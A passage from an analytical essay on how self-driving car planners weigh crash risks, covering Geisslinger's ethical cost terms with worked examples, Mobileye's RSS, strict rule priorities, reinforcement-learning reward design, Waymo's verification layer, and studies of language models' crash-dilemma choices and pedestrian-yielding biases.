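- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1. It ignores how likely that harm is. They derive it from John Rawls, the American political philosopher who argued that a just society should give priority to its worst-off members.

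A fourth term, J_R, reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger.

Geisslinger uses invented cases to show why he would not rely on a single principle. A planner using only the Bayes principle would give one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, and another person no risk, rather than give both a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. A planner using only the equality principle would inflict the greatest possible harm on two people for certain rather than give one of them a 10% chance of a slight injury, because the certain harm is the same for both. A planner using only the worst-harm principle would cause two people certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 rather than expose both to a 50% chance of a harm of 1, although the second option has a lower total risk.

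### Brake or swerve: a worked example

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road while a cyclist is in the next lane. If the car brakes in its lane, it has a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian with a harm of 0.2, so her risk is 0.18. If it swerves, it will probably miss her, but it has a 25% chance of hitting the cyclist at higher speed with a harm of 0.5, so the cyclist's risk is 0.125. These numbers are invented. All weights and γ are 1, and nobody is at fault. No trajectory is valid, so only risk counts.

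| | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to pedestrian | 0.180 | 0.020 |
| Risk to cyclist | 0 | 0.125 |
| Risk to occupant | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| J_B (average risk) | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| J_E (average difference) | 0.120 | 0.073 |
| J_M (greatest possible harm) | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Total cost | 0.383 | 0.627 |

The car brakes because braking has the lower total cost. But swerving is better on both average risk and equality, so the decision depends entirely on J_M. With a weight w on that term, braking costs 0.183 + 0.2w and swerving costs 0.127 + 0.5w, so braking has the lower cost only when w is above about 0.19. An engineer who cut the weight from 0.20 to 0.18, perhaps to make the car less cautious in other situations, would make it swerve towards the cyclist in this one.

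Revisions that leave the weights alone can have the same effect. With all weights at 1, the car brakes if γ is 4 and swerves if γ is 5, although γ looks like a technical detail. Geisslinger introduced it to bring the worst-harm term down to the same range as the others, because that term leaves out the probabilities, which are usually small. The car would also swerve if an engineer refitted the harm curve to new crash data and the cyclist's expected harm fell from 0.5 to 0.3, though the list of ethical weights would stay the same.

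The example also shows three weaknesses in the formulas. The most obvious is that J_M does not account for probability. If the chance of hitting the cyclist were 1% instead of 25%, swerving would still score 0.523, and the car would still brake despite a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian. A higher γ or a lower weight makes this less likely but does not remove the cause.

A less obvious problem is that the car's choice between the pedestrian and the cyclist can depend on how many bystanders are present, which is hard to defend. Geisslinger and colleagues divide J_B by the number of road users and J_E by the number of pairs, so that the scores don't grow with the size of the crowd, but they do not divide J_M. If J_M has a weight of 0.1 and only the three people in the example are present, the car swerves. If there are also seven people on the far pavement, whom neither manoeuvre can touch,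 the car brakes, because the extra people lower the average risk and the average difference and so make J_M relatively more important.

The equality term can also make the planner endanger someone for no one's benefit. Suppose the car could brake while drifting slightly towards the cyclist, which raises her risk from 0 to 0.009 and helps neither of the others. As long as she could suffer no more harm than the pedestrian, the average risk rises by 0.003, the average difference falls by 0.006, and the total cost drops from 0.383 to 0.380, so the planner chooses to drift. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection: valuing equality for its own sake can make a change seem an improvement when somebody loses and nobody gains. It can happen in these formulas whenever the weight on J_E is more than half the weight on J_B, as it was in the preprint's simulations, which used equal weights.

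A company could easily prevent this last fault by forbidding such weights. Before computing scores, it could also discard every trajectory that is worse for somebody and better for nobody. Fixing the bystander problem requires changing the formula, for example to count only people whom at least one trajectory puts at risk.

### Giving less weight to people at fault

The responsibility term is the most controversial part of the planner. Geisslinger and colleagues think that if a pedestrian runs a red light into the path of a car, her risk should count for somewhat less than that of a cyclist riding lawfully. They want to be fair to people who follow the rules, and they worry that people will step in front of self-driving cars knowing the cars will stop.

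The planner decides who is responsible by computing a reachable set for each road user, which is the area that person could reach both physically and legally. If a potential collision lies outside that area, the planner may assign the person a responsibility value r, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Drivers of motor vehicles get a small value even if they obey every rule, because a heavy vehicle makes traffic more dangerous. The value for each kind of offence has not been settled. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

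The preprint's formula for this term contains a serious mistake. For each person, it subtracts r × R, the person's responsibility value times their risk, from the average risk. But that person's risk adds only R / n to the average over n road users, so their net contribution is R × (1/n − r), which is negative whenever r is greater than 1/n. With ten road users, the limit is 0.1. If a pedestrian has a responsibility value of 0.5, every increase in her risk then lowers this part of the score, as if hurting her were a benefit. The other terms rise with her risk, but they may be too weak to offset this. With 20 road users, the limit falls to 0.05, which even the small value that every driver receives could exceed.

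According to the preprint, the algorithm never tries to increase the risk to responsible people without any benefit, but under the printed formula it can. In his dissertation, Geisslinger writes that this design "bears substantial danger" because the car could deliberately punish someone. He instead divides the responsibility term by n, which leaves R × (1 − r) / n. This is always positive, so the planner gives the responsible person less weight but never gains from hurting her.

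The printed formula does not show whether the software ever contained the mistake. Anyone can compare the two, because the code is public in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* repository, which belongs to the institute where Geisslinger worked. The mistake cannot have affected the published test results, because the test left out the responsibility term. One advantage of written formulas is that a reader can find this kind of fault before any car drives with it. If a neural network had learned the same tendency, someone would have had to discover it from the car's behaviour.

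### What 2,000 simulated scenarios showed

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 scenarios on CommonRoad, a public simulation platform. Some scenarios replay recorded traffic and others are handmade emergencies. The researchers compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to the car itself, and a standard planner, which had no risk term.

The ethical planner in the preprint weighted all its risk principles equally. The researchers compared the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users. The car's own risks were about as low with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while the risks to others, especially vulnerable road users, were clearly lower. The ethical planner's advantage was smaller in actual collisions, where the total harm to people outside the car was similar with both planners, but there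 were too few accidents to draw firm conclusions.

For his dissertation, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from an online survey. He also ran each principle on its own. The figures below are the sum of the estimated harm in all collisions, where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user:

| Planner | The car itself | All other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
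| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined (ethical) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Most of the improvement comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the standard one, since a car that avoids crashes to reduce its own risk also protects the people it would have hit. The standard planner was a weak baseline, though, because a company's planner would presumably have some other way of keeping its distance from people.

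The combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by a further 1.91 compared with the selfish planner. Most of that harm seems to have shifted to people in other vehicles. In Geisslinger's figures, harm to them rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23 (the figure for all other road users minus the figure for vulnerable ones), while harm to the car rose by 0.51. He describes the change as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the car, which leaves out the larger increase. The result may still be fair, because people in other vehicles have a metal body around them.

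The test gives little reason to prefer the combined planner to one that simply minimises average risk. The combined planner caused 0.08 less harm to vulnerable road users but 0.31 more harm in total. Both differences are smaller than the harm from a single severe crash in 2,000 scenarios, so either could be due to chance. The worst-harm principle is meant to protect whoever is worst off, but it did badly on its own, and vulnerable road users suffered more under it than under the selfish planner.

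Other road users in the simulation follow fixed paths and do not react to the car, so a vehicle may slowly drive into the back of it when any real driver would have braked. The researchers left out the responsibility term because only the car can prevent a collision in these simulations. The scenarios are also much harder than ordinary driving. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other.

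Fixed traffic may also explain an odd result about the maximum acceptable risk. The combined planner's total harm fell from 15.21 with no limit to 12.00 as Geisslinger tightened the limit to 0.00001, then rose to 12.73 when he made it ten times stricter. He suggests that driving slowly or stopping can cause accidents when nobody else gives way. On a real road, other drivers would usually react, though a car that stops unexpectedly can still cause a crash. A regulator therefore cannot use this test to choose the limit, or assume that a stricter limit is always safer.

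The survey weights are less well supported than their two decimal places suggest. In each of nine questions, participants had to choose between two distributions of risk, with numbers such as an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6. Their answers gave average weights of about 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for worst harm. The three terms describe many people's choices fairly well, since some set of weights fitted all nine answers for about 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. But the averages come from only 247 people, four-fifths of them men and most of them German, who disagreed so widely about how much the worst harm should matter that few would have chosen the average weights themselves.

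Anyone with a suitable computer can try other weights. According to TUMFTM, running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics card.

### The objection that the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo, the lawyer and the philosopher whose 2025 book relied on the disputed 81.6%, criticised the Munich planner in a 2023 comment, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a later planning study, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

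The principles conflict in simulation as well as in the brake-or-swerve example. Geisslinger compared the trajectories that the different principles would choose, and in some scenarios their positions two seconds ahead were on average more than 10 m apart. In his dissertation, he treats such conflicts as the reason for combining principles, because each one prevents the mistakes of the others.

That answers the objection only in part. When two principles conflict, a weighted sum always produces a decision, but the reason for it is that one number was larger than another. None of the three principles justifies giving worst harm a weight of 0.35. People who believe in minimising total risk and people who believe in equal treatment will each regard the other's term in the formula as an error. A compromise between them can still be reasonable, as a tax law can be without following from any single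 theory of justice, but its authority has to come from whoever agreed to it. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair, in their later book, leave that decision to the public.

The criticism about context applies most strongly to the worst-harm term. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over a whole life. J_M measures the worst possible injury in the next few seconds, whoever might suffer it and however unlikely it is. A one-in-a-million risk of serious injury does not make a cyclist badly off in Rawls's sense. The worst-harm planner's poor result in simulation suggests that the principle does not transfer well to driving, and engineers could drop it and keep the rest of the method.

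### Counting the risk that others face

Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that planners estimate risk from the car's point of view, although the same situation may be more dangerous from someone else's, because the two sides of a collision suffer different harm and have different information. When a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and moves in ahead, its sensors may show a comfortable gap, but the other driver has not seen the car approaching.

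The Munich planner accounts for differences in harm but not for differences in information. Its formula for Δv gives a pedestrian and a car very different values for the same impact, so the claim that it accounts for neither difference is wrong about harm.

Their own planner can minimise one of three costs. The egoistic cost measures the risk others pose to the car, the altruistic cost measures the risk the car poses to them, and the collective cost is the average of the two. The planner also weighs the chosen cost against staying on the planned route at the planned speed. The researchers ran the planner in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They repeated each scenario with low, moderate and high uncertainty among other road users about what the car would do.

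The collective version reduced the risk cost to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3% compared with the egoistic version, and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7%. At one junction, the egoistic car turned left just before another vehicle arrived, while the collective car waited. Despite this caution, the collective car travelled almost exactly as far as the egoistic one at the T-junctions, about 52 m on average. When others could easily predict its movements, it drove more assertively and merged into a narrow gap.

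The purely altruistic version, which gives no weight to the car's own occupants, did worst. Compared with the collective version, it put the car at much greater risk without reliably making others safer. Even someone who cares mainly about pedestrians therefore has little reason to prefer it to the collective version as an alternative to a selfish car.

The percentages are less informative than they look, because the researchers measured success with the same risk formulas that the planner minimises. A planner that minimises two risks together will usually score better on their sum than one that ignores one of them. They do not report injuries or collisions, so the results don't show whether a 22.3% lower risk by these formulas would mean 22.3% less harm. They also had to make up the other drivers' uncertainty about where the car would go. They widened or narrowed the car's forecast of its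 own movement by the same factor for every driver, although a driver with the car in her blind spot knows less than one looking straight at it. As in Munich, the other vehicles did not react.

The study shows that the car behaves differently when its planner takes account of what other people can see. This matters when the car cuts in ahead of a driver or passes a cyclist from behind. It probably matters less in the last half-second before an unavoidable crash, when a pedestrian can do very little even if they see the car coming.

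### Strict priorities instead of weights

A planner can put its aims in a fixed order instead of adding everything up. It first finds the trajectories that do best on the most important aim, then uses the next aim only to choose among those. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters are equal. In 2020 Wang and colleagues published a car controller that works this way. Researchers at the self-driving company nuTonomy had proposed a more flexible version, called a rulebook, in 2019. It ranks rules such as "do not hit a person" above others such as "stay in the lane", but it does not have to rank every rule against every other.

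A priority order is easier to understand than a set of weights. If protecting people ranks above protecting property, a reader can see without a calculation that no number of scratched cars can outweigh an injury. A priority order is therefore a natural way to program a legal rule that puts life above property. Revisions are also easy to describe, since the engineer adds a rule or moves one up or down, and a lower rule can never override a higher one by accident.

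Ranking criteria in a strict order has the same weakness as giving life absolute priority over injury, because a tiny difference in the top criterion overrides all the others. In the brake-or-swerve example, a planner that puts total risk first will swerve, because swerving has a total risk of 0.160 and braking has 0.189. If the total for braking were 0.161, the planner would still swerve, even though its estimates cannot be that accurate and swerving could cause a much worse injury.

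Engineers can soften this by treating small differences as ties. A planner might move on to the next rule whenever two trajectories differ in total risk by less than 0.03. The difference in the example is 0.029, so the planner would move on, and if the next rule were based on the greatest possible harm, the car would brake. With a tolerance of 0.02, it would swerve. The choice between the pedestrian and the cyclist still depends on a number, but that number is now a tolerance instead of a weight, and someone looking only at the order of the rules would miss it.

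The Munich planner combines the two methods. Its validity levels form a strict order, and it uses weights only within a level. That seems the better arrangement for crash decisions. A strict order suits comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, such as protecting a person before a parked van. When two people both face some risk, almost any fixed order will eventually give an absurd answer, while weights at least let a large difference in risk to one person outweigh a small difference in risk to the other.

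### Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that define a careful driver's duties to others. The car must keep a safe distance, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way and must be cautious where it cannot see. It must also avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, and that there would be no collisions if everyone followed them.

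The rule on following distance shows how this works. The car behind must be able to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The minimum distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind and u that of the car in front. The response time is ρ, and a is the most that the car behind might still accelerate during it. That car then brakes at no less than b, while the car in front brakes at no more than B. The formula adds the distance that the rear car covers before and during braking, then subtracts the distance that the front car needs to stop.

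If both cars travel at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 23 m. Raising b to 6 m/s² reduces it to about 14 m. Revising RSS therefore means changing a physical assumption, which people can test on a track, whereas no test can show whether worst harm deserves a weight of 0.35. But a car that relies on braking at 6 m/s² will be too close to the car ahead on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s².

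RSS is designed to keep the car out of dangerous situations, and it gives much less guidance once a crash is unavoidable. It doesn't estimate injuries or compare harm to a pedestrian with harm to a cyclist. In the brake-or-swerve example, it would rule out a swerve into the cyclist's path because that could cause a new collision, so the car would brake. The car would do so even if braking were certain to kill the pedestrian and swerving risked only bruising the cyclist. UN Regulation 157 has the same gap because it also requires that a swerve not cause another collision.

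Critics also doubt that staying free of blame is the right aim. Geisslinger cites early research suggesting that planners built only on responsibility may put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents. The last RSS rule partly addresses this concern by requiring the car to avoid a crash even when someone else would be at fault. But the requirement doesn't apply when every way out involves a collision, so it doesn't cover unavoidable crashes. Geisslinger's planner does cover them because it weighs fault along with other factors, but someone must then decide how much a person's fault should count against her.

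A manufacturer could use RSS as a check on another planner, including one that learns from data, by blocking any trajectory that breaks the rules. If RSS blocks the swerve in the example, lowering the weight on worst harm from 0.20 to 0.18 will change nothing there, because the car brakes either way. The new weight will still apply wherever RSS allows both options. If a revision months later relaxes the check, the earlier weight change may cause the car to start swerving in a scene that nobody was working on.

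## Planners learned from data

To build a planner learned from data, engineers give a neural network a great many driving situations, and a training program adjusts the millions of numbers inside it until its output scores well. The result is a policy, a function that takes in the scene and returns a trajectory, or steering and brake commands directly. It has no weight on worst harm that an engineer could cut from 0.20 to 0.18.

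### Imitating human drivers

In imitation learning, the examples come from recordings of people driving. Each one pairs the recorded scene, s, with what the driver did next, a. In its simplest form, training looks for the network f that minimises

Σ (f(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

which is the squared gap between the network's output and the driver's action, added up over all examples. Nobody has to define good driving, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

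The same formula makes imitation a poor way to learn crash behaviour. Every example counts equally, so a handful of emergencies among millions of ordinary scenes barely affects the sum. Those emergencies also show what startled people did, which may not be what they should have done. Squared error also favours averages. If half the recorded drivers steered 2 m left around an obstacle and half steered 2 m right, the output with the lowest error goes straight into it. Engineers can avoid this averaging by having the network propose several trajectories with a probability for each, but the system then needs a way to choose among them.

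Small mistakes also accumulate. Once the car has drifted slightly off course, it is in a position that careful drivers were seldom in, so the network has few examples of how to recover. *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* is a research project on policies trained by reinforcement learning, the other main method. Its 2026 conference slides list similar failures, including late braking in fog and drifting sideways near intersections.

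### Learning from rewards

The other method, reinforcement learning, trains the policy in a simulator. After each step the policy receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher total rewards more likely. Training can include thousands of crashes that nobody could record or stage, but someone has to choose the reward for each kind of crash.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) lists the rewards and penalties for its simulated car. The car receives 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. It also earns smaller rewards for speed, progress and smoothness.

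Taken alone, these numbers amount to an odd crash policy, in which a car that must either hit a pedestrian or roll onto an empty verge gains nothing by choosing the verge. If the car had to choose between never arriving and making a trip with a chance p of hitting a pedestrian, the average result of going would be 25(1 − p) − 15p, which is positive for any p below 62.5%. Li and Okhrin add a separate measure of risk for this reason, but their baseline is a planner trained on the reward alone.

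### Why no one can edit the crash decision

In a learned policy, the same numbers help determine how the car passes a parked van and what it does when a child runs out from behind one. An engineer who changed one of these numbers by hand would slightly alter both behaviors and could not predict how.

In reinforcement learning, someone did write down the 15 points for a pedestrian, but only the simulator uses that number, not the car on the road. Changing it to 150 has no effect until engineers train the policy again. The new policy may then differ in situations that have nothing to do with pedestrians, because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Engineers can therefore change what the policy learns from or add something outside the policy to overrule it, but both are less precise than editing a formula.

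### Changing the examples

The most direct way to revise a learned planner is to add, remove or correct training examples. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a loop in which software called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and the company then generates better manoeuvres and trains on them. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more miles driven without a human driver.

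Adding examples of rare events to the training data makes the network treat those events as more common than they are. Suppose that an indistinct shape in the road is a person once in 1,000 times and otherwise a plastic bag. If engineers include 100 times as many examples with people, the shape is a person in about 9% of the training examples. The car will brake more readily for people, as intended, but also for bags, and braking for a bag can cause a rear-end collision.

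Fine-tuning is a quicker version, in which engineers train a finished network a little more on a small set of rare scenes. This can affect almost any part of the car's driving, because the extra training adjusts the same numbers that produce ordinary driving, and the network can lose skills that the new scenes do not exercise. The earlier result with ReCogDrive, whose normal driving barely suffered, is encouraging, but an average score can hide the loss of one rare skill. Engineers usually mix ordinary scenes back in to limit the damage, but this also weakens what the network learns from the rare ones.

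### Changing the reward or adding a limit

Raising a penalty in the reward is easy. With a penalty of 150 points for hitting a pedestrian instead of 15, the car in the earlier calculation would go only if the chance of hitting one were below about 14%. But the penalty has to be balanced against the other terms in the reward. If it is too low, the policy puts people at risk to make progress, and if it is too high, the policy may learn that standing still is safest.

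A constraint avoids some of this guesswork. Training then maximises the average reward subject to

average cost ≤ η

where the cost measures danger and η is a limit that the engineers choose. A common method subtracts λ × cost from the reward and raises λ for as long as the policy exceeds the limit, so the engineers set the level of danger and training finds the penalty. Li, Yuan and colleagues use such a limit for merging and adjust it to the user's own taste for risk. That is a questionable choice, since a driver in the next lane bears part of the risk and has no say in it.

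The limit usually applies to an average over many trips, which can hide a disaster on one of them. A policy that scores 0.5 on each of 99 trips and 50 on the hundredth averages 0.995, so it passes a limit of 1. The Munich planner checks every trajectory against a maximum acceptable risk as it drives, but a limit used only in training leaves no such threshold in the car to check.

Other researchers change how the policy values dangerous actions. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) train separate networks to estimate danger at intersections, alongside the one that estimates reward. In *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give every unsafe action a very low value so that the policy avoids it, and report nearly the highest possible safety on driving and other control tasks. This second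 method suits situations where a safe action is available. In an unavoidable crash, every action is unsafe, and if they all have about the same low value, the policy has little basis for choosing the least harmful one.

### A policy trained on the Munich risk formulas

Li and Okhrin combine a constraint with the ethical formulas from Munich. They measure risk as the Munich planner does, and their cost function adds that planner's terms for average risk, equality and worst harm with equal weights. They also train a selfish version, whose cost function includes only the risk to the car.

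The policy chooses a target speed, a target sideways position and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. Conventional software then computes a smooth path and follows it. The policy receives the positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, without sensor errors.

Li and Okhrin found that danger was rare even in simulation. The cost, which measures danger, was close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes, so a policy learning from randomly chosen past steps would seldom revisit the spikes. Their training program replays a step more often when the policy's forecast of reward or cost was badly wrong, and it continually adjusts the relative importance of the two errors. To keep this from biasing what the policy learns, it also gives frequently replayed steps less weight. The network has a memory of recent moments, which helps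 it anticipate what other road users will do.

They trained each version for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 scenes from recorded American traffic, which Waymo had published, and tested it on 75 others. The comparison planners each lacked one ingredient. These are the average risks with a cost limit of 0.6, which was the strictest (the first three planners have no limit):

| Planner | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
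|---|---|---|
| Standard (reward only) | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Selfish, without memory | 0.158 | 0.044 |
| Ethical, without memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Selfish, without special replay | 0.154 | 0.044 |
| Ethical, without special replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Selfish, full method | 0.099 | 0.041 |
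| Ethical, full method | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The full ethical policy exposed others to 82% less risk than the standard planner and 28% less than the selfish version of the policy. It also had the lowest risk to the car itself. With the standard planner, there were often less than two seconds to a collision while the risk to others was above 0.25. This happened three times with the ethical policy, each an isolated case.

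The scenes Li and Okhrin describe in detail are of ordinary driving. On a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, the ethical policy stayed behind a cyclist whom the other planners tried to overtake. When a vehicle turned into its path from a side road, the ethical policy gave way despite having priority, while the standard planner and the version without special replay crashed.

The table's rows for the incomplete methods are the most useful ones for anyone planning a revision. Without memory, the policy trained to protect everyone put others at more risk than the one trained to protect only itself (0.213 against 0.158), and the same was true at the other two limits. Two policies with the same written ethics can behave quite differently because of an engineering detail, so reading the cost function is not enough to know what a learned planner will do.

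The limit is also an unreliable control. Tightening it from 1.0 to 0.75 to 0.6 lowered the ethical policy's risk to others from 0.099 to 0.088 to 0.071. But the selfish policy's risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157, then fell to 0.099, and its risk to the car was lowest under the loosest limit. Li and Okhrin nevertheless write that tightening the limit reduced risk in both modes.

The gain over the standard planner is large, but the ethical and selfish versions differ by less than the spread of values within either. The test measures success with much the same formulas that the training minimised, as with the Munich and Tolksdorf planners. The abstract reports 25–45% fewer conflicts, but the risk tables contain no corresponding figure. The method also protects pedestrians and cyclists more crudely than it does vehicles. It does not yet forecast their paths, and the paper lists only one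 set of constants for the harm curve, whereas the Munich planner has separate constants for people not enclosed in a vehicle. As printed, the formula also appears to assign no risk to someone whose expected position is just clear of the car, however uncertain that position is.

### Safety layers around a learned planner

A company can also leave the policy unchanged and add a layer that checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Engineers can revise a rule in this layer without retraining anything and can state exactly what it forbids. But false alarms become a problem. If the planner proposes ten trajectories a second and the layer wrongly rejects one in 100,000, the car brakes or swerves unnecessarily about once every three hours. Each rejection also takes the car off the policy's planned path and into a situation that may have been rare in its training.

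Waymo has published the most about such an arrangement. According to its 2025 account, one large model has a fast part that processes camera, lidar and radar data and a slower part, trained with Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Smaller versions of the model run in the car and generate trajectories, which a separate layer verifies. Waymo trains the driving model further with reinforcement learning in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the verification layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that would violate them or risk a collision.

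This layer is only partly rule-based, because Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and says its techniques include reinforcement learning. It is also unclear how independent the layer is, since Waymo writes that the large model also produces signals for checking trajectories, and that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from that model. Waymo presents the Critic as a way to stop the driving software from "grading its own homework". But if the shared model tends to miss people in wheelchairs, for example, the simulator may contain few of them, and the Critic may not flag it when the car passes one too closely.

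These are company claims, and neither document reports how often the layer intervenes or cites an outside test of it. Waymo also has reasons to publicise it. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the 2025 account as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), a Waymo vice president warns that competitors introduce risks by relying on single end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data straight into driving commands, as Tesla's does. A single network is hard to inspect, but that does not show that Waymo's layer catches the errors that matter. Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026, months after the company had described the layer, so the layer either did not forbid entering closed lanes or did not recognise the closure.

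When a crash is unavoidable, a layer that only rejects trajectories cannot choose one, because every trajectory risks a collision. The system has to rank the bad options some other way, perhaps with the policy, a fixed fallback such as full braking, or a score like the one Waymo's software once gave a utility pole. Waymo has not published which it uses.

### Crash dilemmas put to language models

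Some researchers want language models to make driving decisions because these models, which are trained mainly on text, contain general knowledge that no driving dataset does. Other researchers have therefore asked such models whom a car should save in a crash.

In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) presented five models from OpenAI and Mistral AI, including GPT-4 and Mistral-Large, with dilemmas in which a car's brakes have failed and it must sacrifice either its passengers or a group of pedestrians. Each group had 2, 4 or 6 members, of whom none, half or all were aged 5 to 29, and none, half or all were female. The passengers' risk of death was 20, 40 or 60%, and the pedestrians' was 40, 60 or 80%. The pedestrians were crossing either legally or illegally. Size, age, sex and risk each had three possible values for each group, and the legality of the crossing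 had two, which gives 3⁸ × 2 = 13,122 possible dilemmas.

Because the factors varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. The models differed significantly. GPT-4's choices depended on the expected number of deaths, but also on age and gender. A car that made the same choices would therefore break the German rule on personal characteristics.

These results don't show that a car running GPT-4 would drive this way. The prompt gave the models the percentage of women and everyone's chance of dying, which no sensor can measure in time. As in the Moral Machine, the models had only two options, and neither was to brake, steer partway or slow down earlier. Xu and colleagues also reworked the prompt over five rounds of 100 scenarios until the answers became stable, so the consistency is partly due to the prompt's wording. Written answers also take time to generate,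 and Waymo considers models that combine images and language too slow for real-time control and uses them only for hints.

A model may give inconsistent answers about the same scene. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed four image-and-language models photographs taken from cars. They kept the scenes in which a model judged that the pedestrian intended to cross and that stopping was necessary and sufficient for a safe crossing. When they asked the same model whether the car should stop, the typical share of yes answers ranged from 1% to 30%, depending on the model. Nvidia's Alpamayo models showed a similar gap between what they wrote and how they drove. Such studies can reveal a bias worth investigating, but only driving tests can show whether it affects when the car brakes.

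### Habits copied from human drivers

*Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) describes a University of Texas at Austin study in which drivers yielded less often to pedestrians who appeared to be male, homeless, or Black or brown. The researchers recorded more than 1,000 hours of video at two intersections, with over 20,000 crossings and more than 3,000 encounters between a pedestrian and a driver. The difference for darker skin and signs of homelessness remained after they accounted for whether people crossed outside the crosswalk or against the signal. Chandra Bhat, who led the project, expects that a driverless car trained on this footage would yield less often to the same people. His team has not tested this by training one, and two intersections in one city cannot represent American driving.

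The mechanism he describes is nonetheless simple. Imitation learning trains a network to match drivers' actions. If drivers brake later for people with shopping carts, a network that receives camera images can learn to do the same, without anyone labelling the carts or deciding that these people matter less. Removing appearance from the input helps, but the network may still learn to brake later from something that correlates with appearance, such as the neighbourhood or the time of day.

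A network that copies human drivers can also exaggerate their habits. Suppose that drivers yield to 55% of one group and 45% of another, and that the network can tell the groups apart. A policy that always takes the more likely action would always yield to the first group and never to the second. If the drivers' rates were 80% and 60%, the same policy would always yield to both groups, and the inequality would disappear. Researchers therefore cannot use a survey of human drivers to predict how biased the trained car will be.

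Yoldas and colleagues also tested text-only models on 3,157 written scenes, identical except for a phrase about the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 61% of scenes when the pedestrian was female and in 92% when the text gave no gender. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with a few differences of about half a percentage point. All four models stopped less often for a paralysed pedestrian, and Qwen-3 did so only 10% of the time, though the models may have predicted that she would not step out. The researchers took each model's most probable answer as its decision, so some of the large gaps may come from small shifts in probability.

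The results only partly support the suggestion in the paper's title that the models inherit the biases of human drivers. One image model stopped more often for people it classified as light-skinned. But another, SPHINX, stopped for 20% of the people it classified as Black and 10% of those it classified as white, and Qwen-3 was least likely to stop for women, whereas drivers in Austin yielded less to men. The models learned from text and images of every kind, so their biases need not match those of drivers.

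Personal traits can also reach a driving model unintentionally. When the researchers had an image model describe the scenes, it mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times without being prompted to. Filtering out such words is a simple revision, and on average the models stopped more often without this information. But Mistral stopped less often when the text left out gender, so developers would need to check the filter on each model.

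A car that has already slowed for someone at the kerb can often still stop if that person steps out. A policy that slows less for some people will therefore lead to unavoidable crashes with them more often, even if the car then brakes equally hard for everyone. A safety layer is unlikely to correct this, because it checks one trajectory at a time, and driving past any one person at the higher speed may be lawful and within the physical limits.

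## From a crash or near miss to a proposed change

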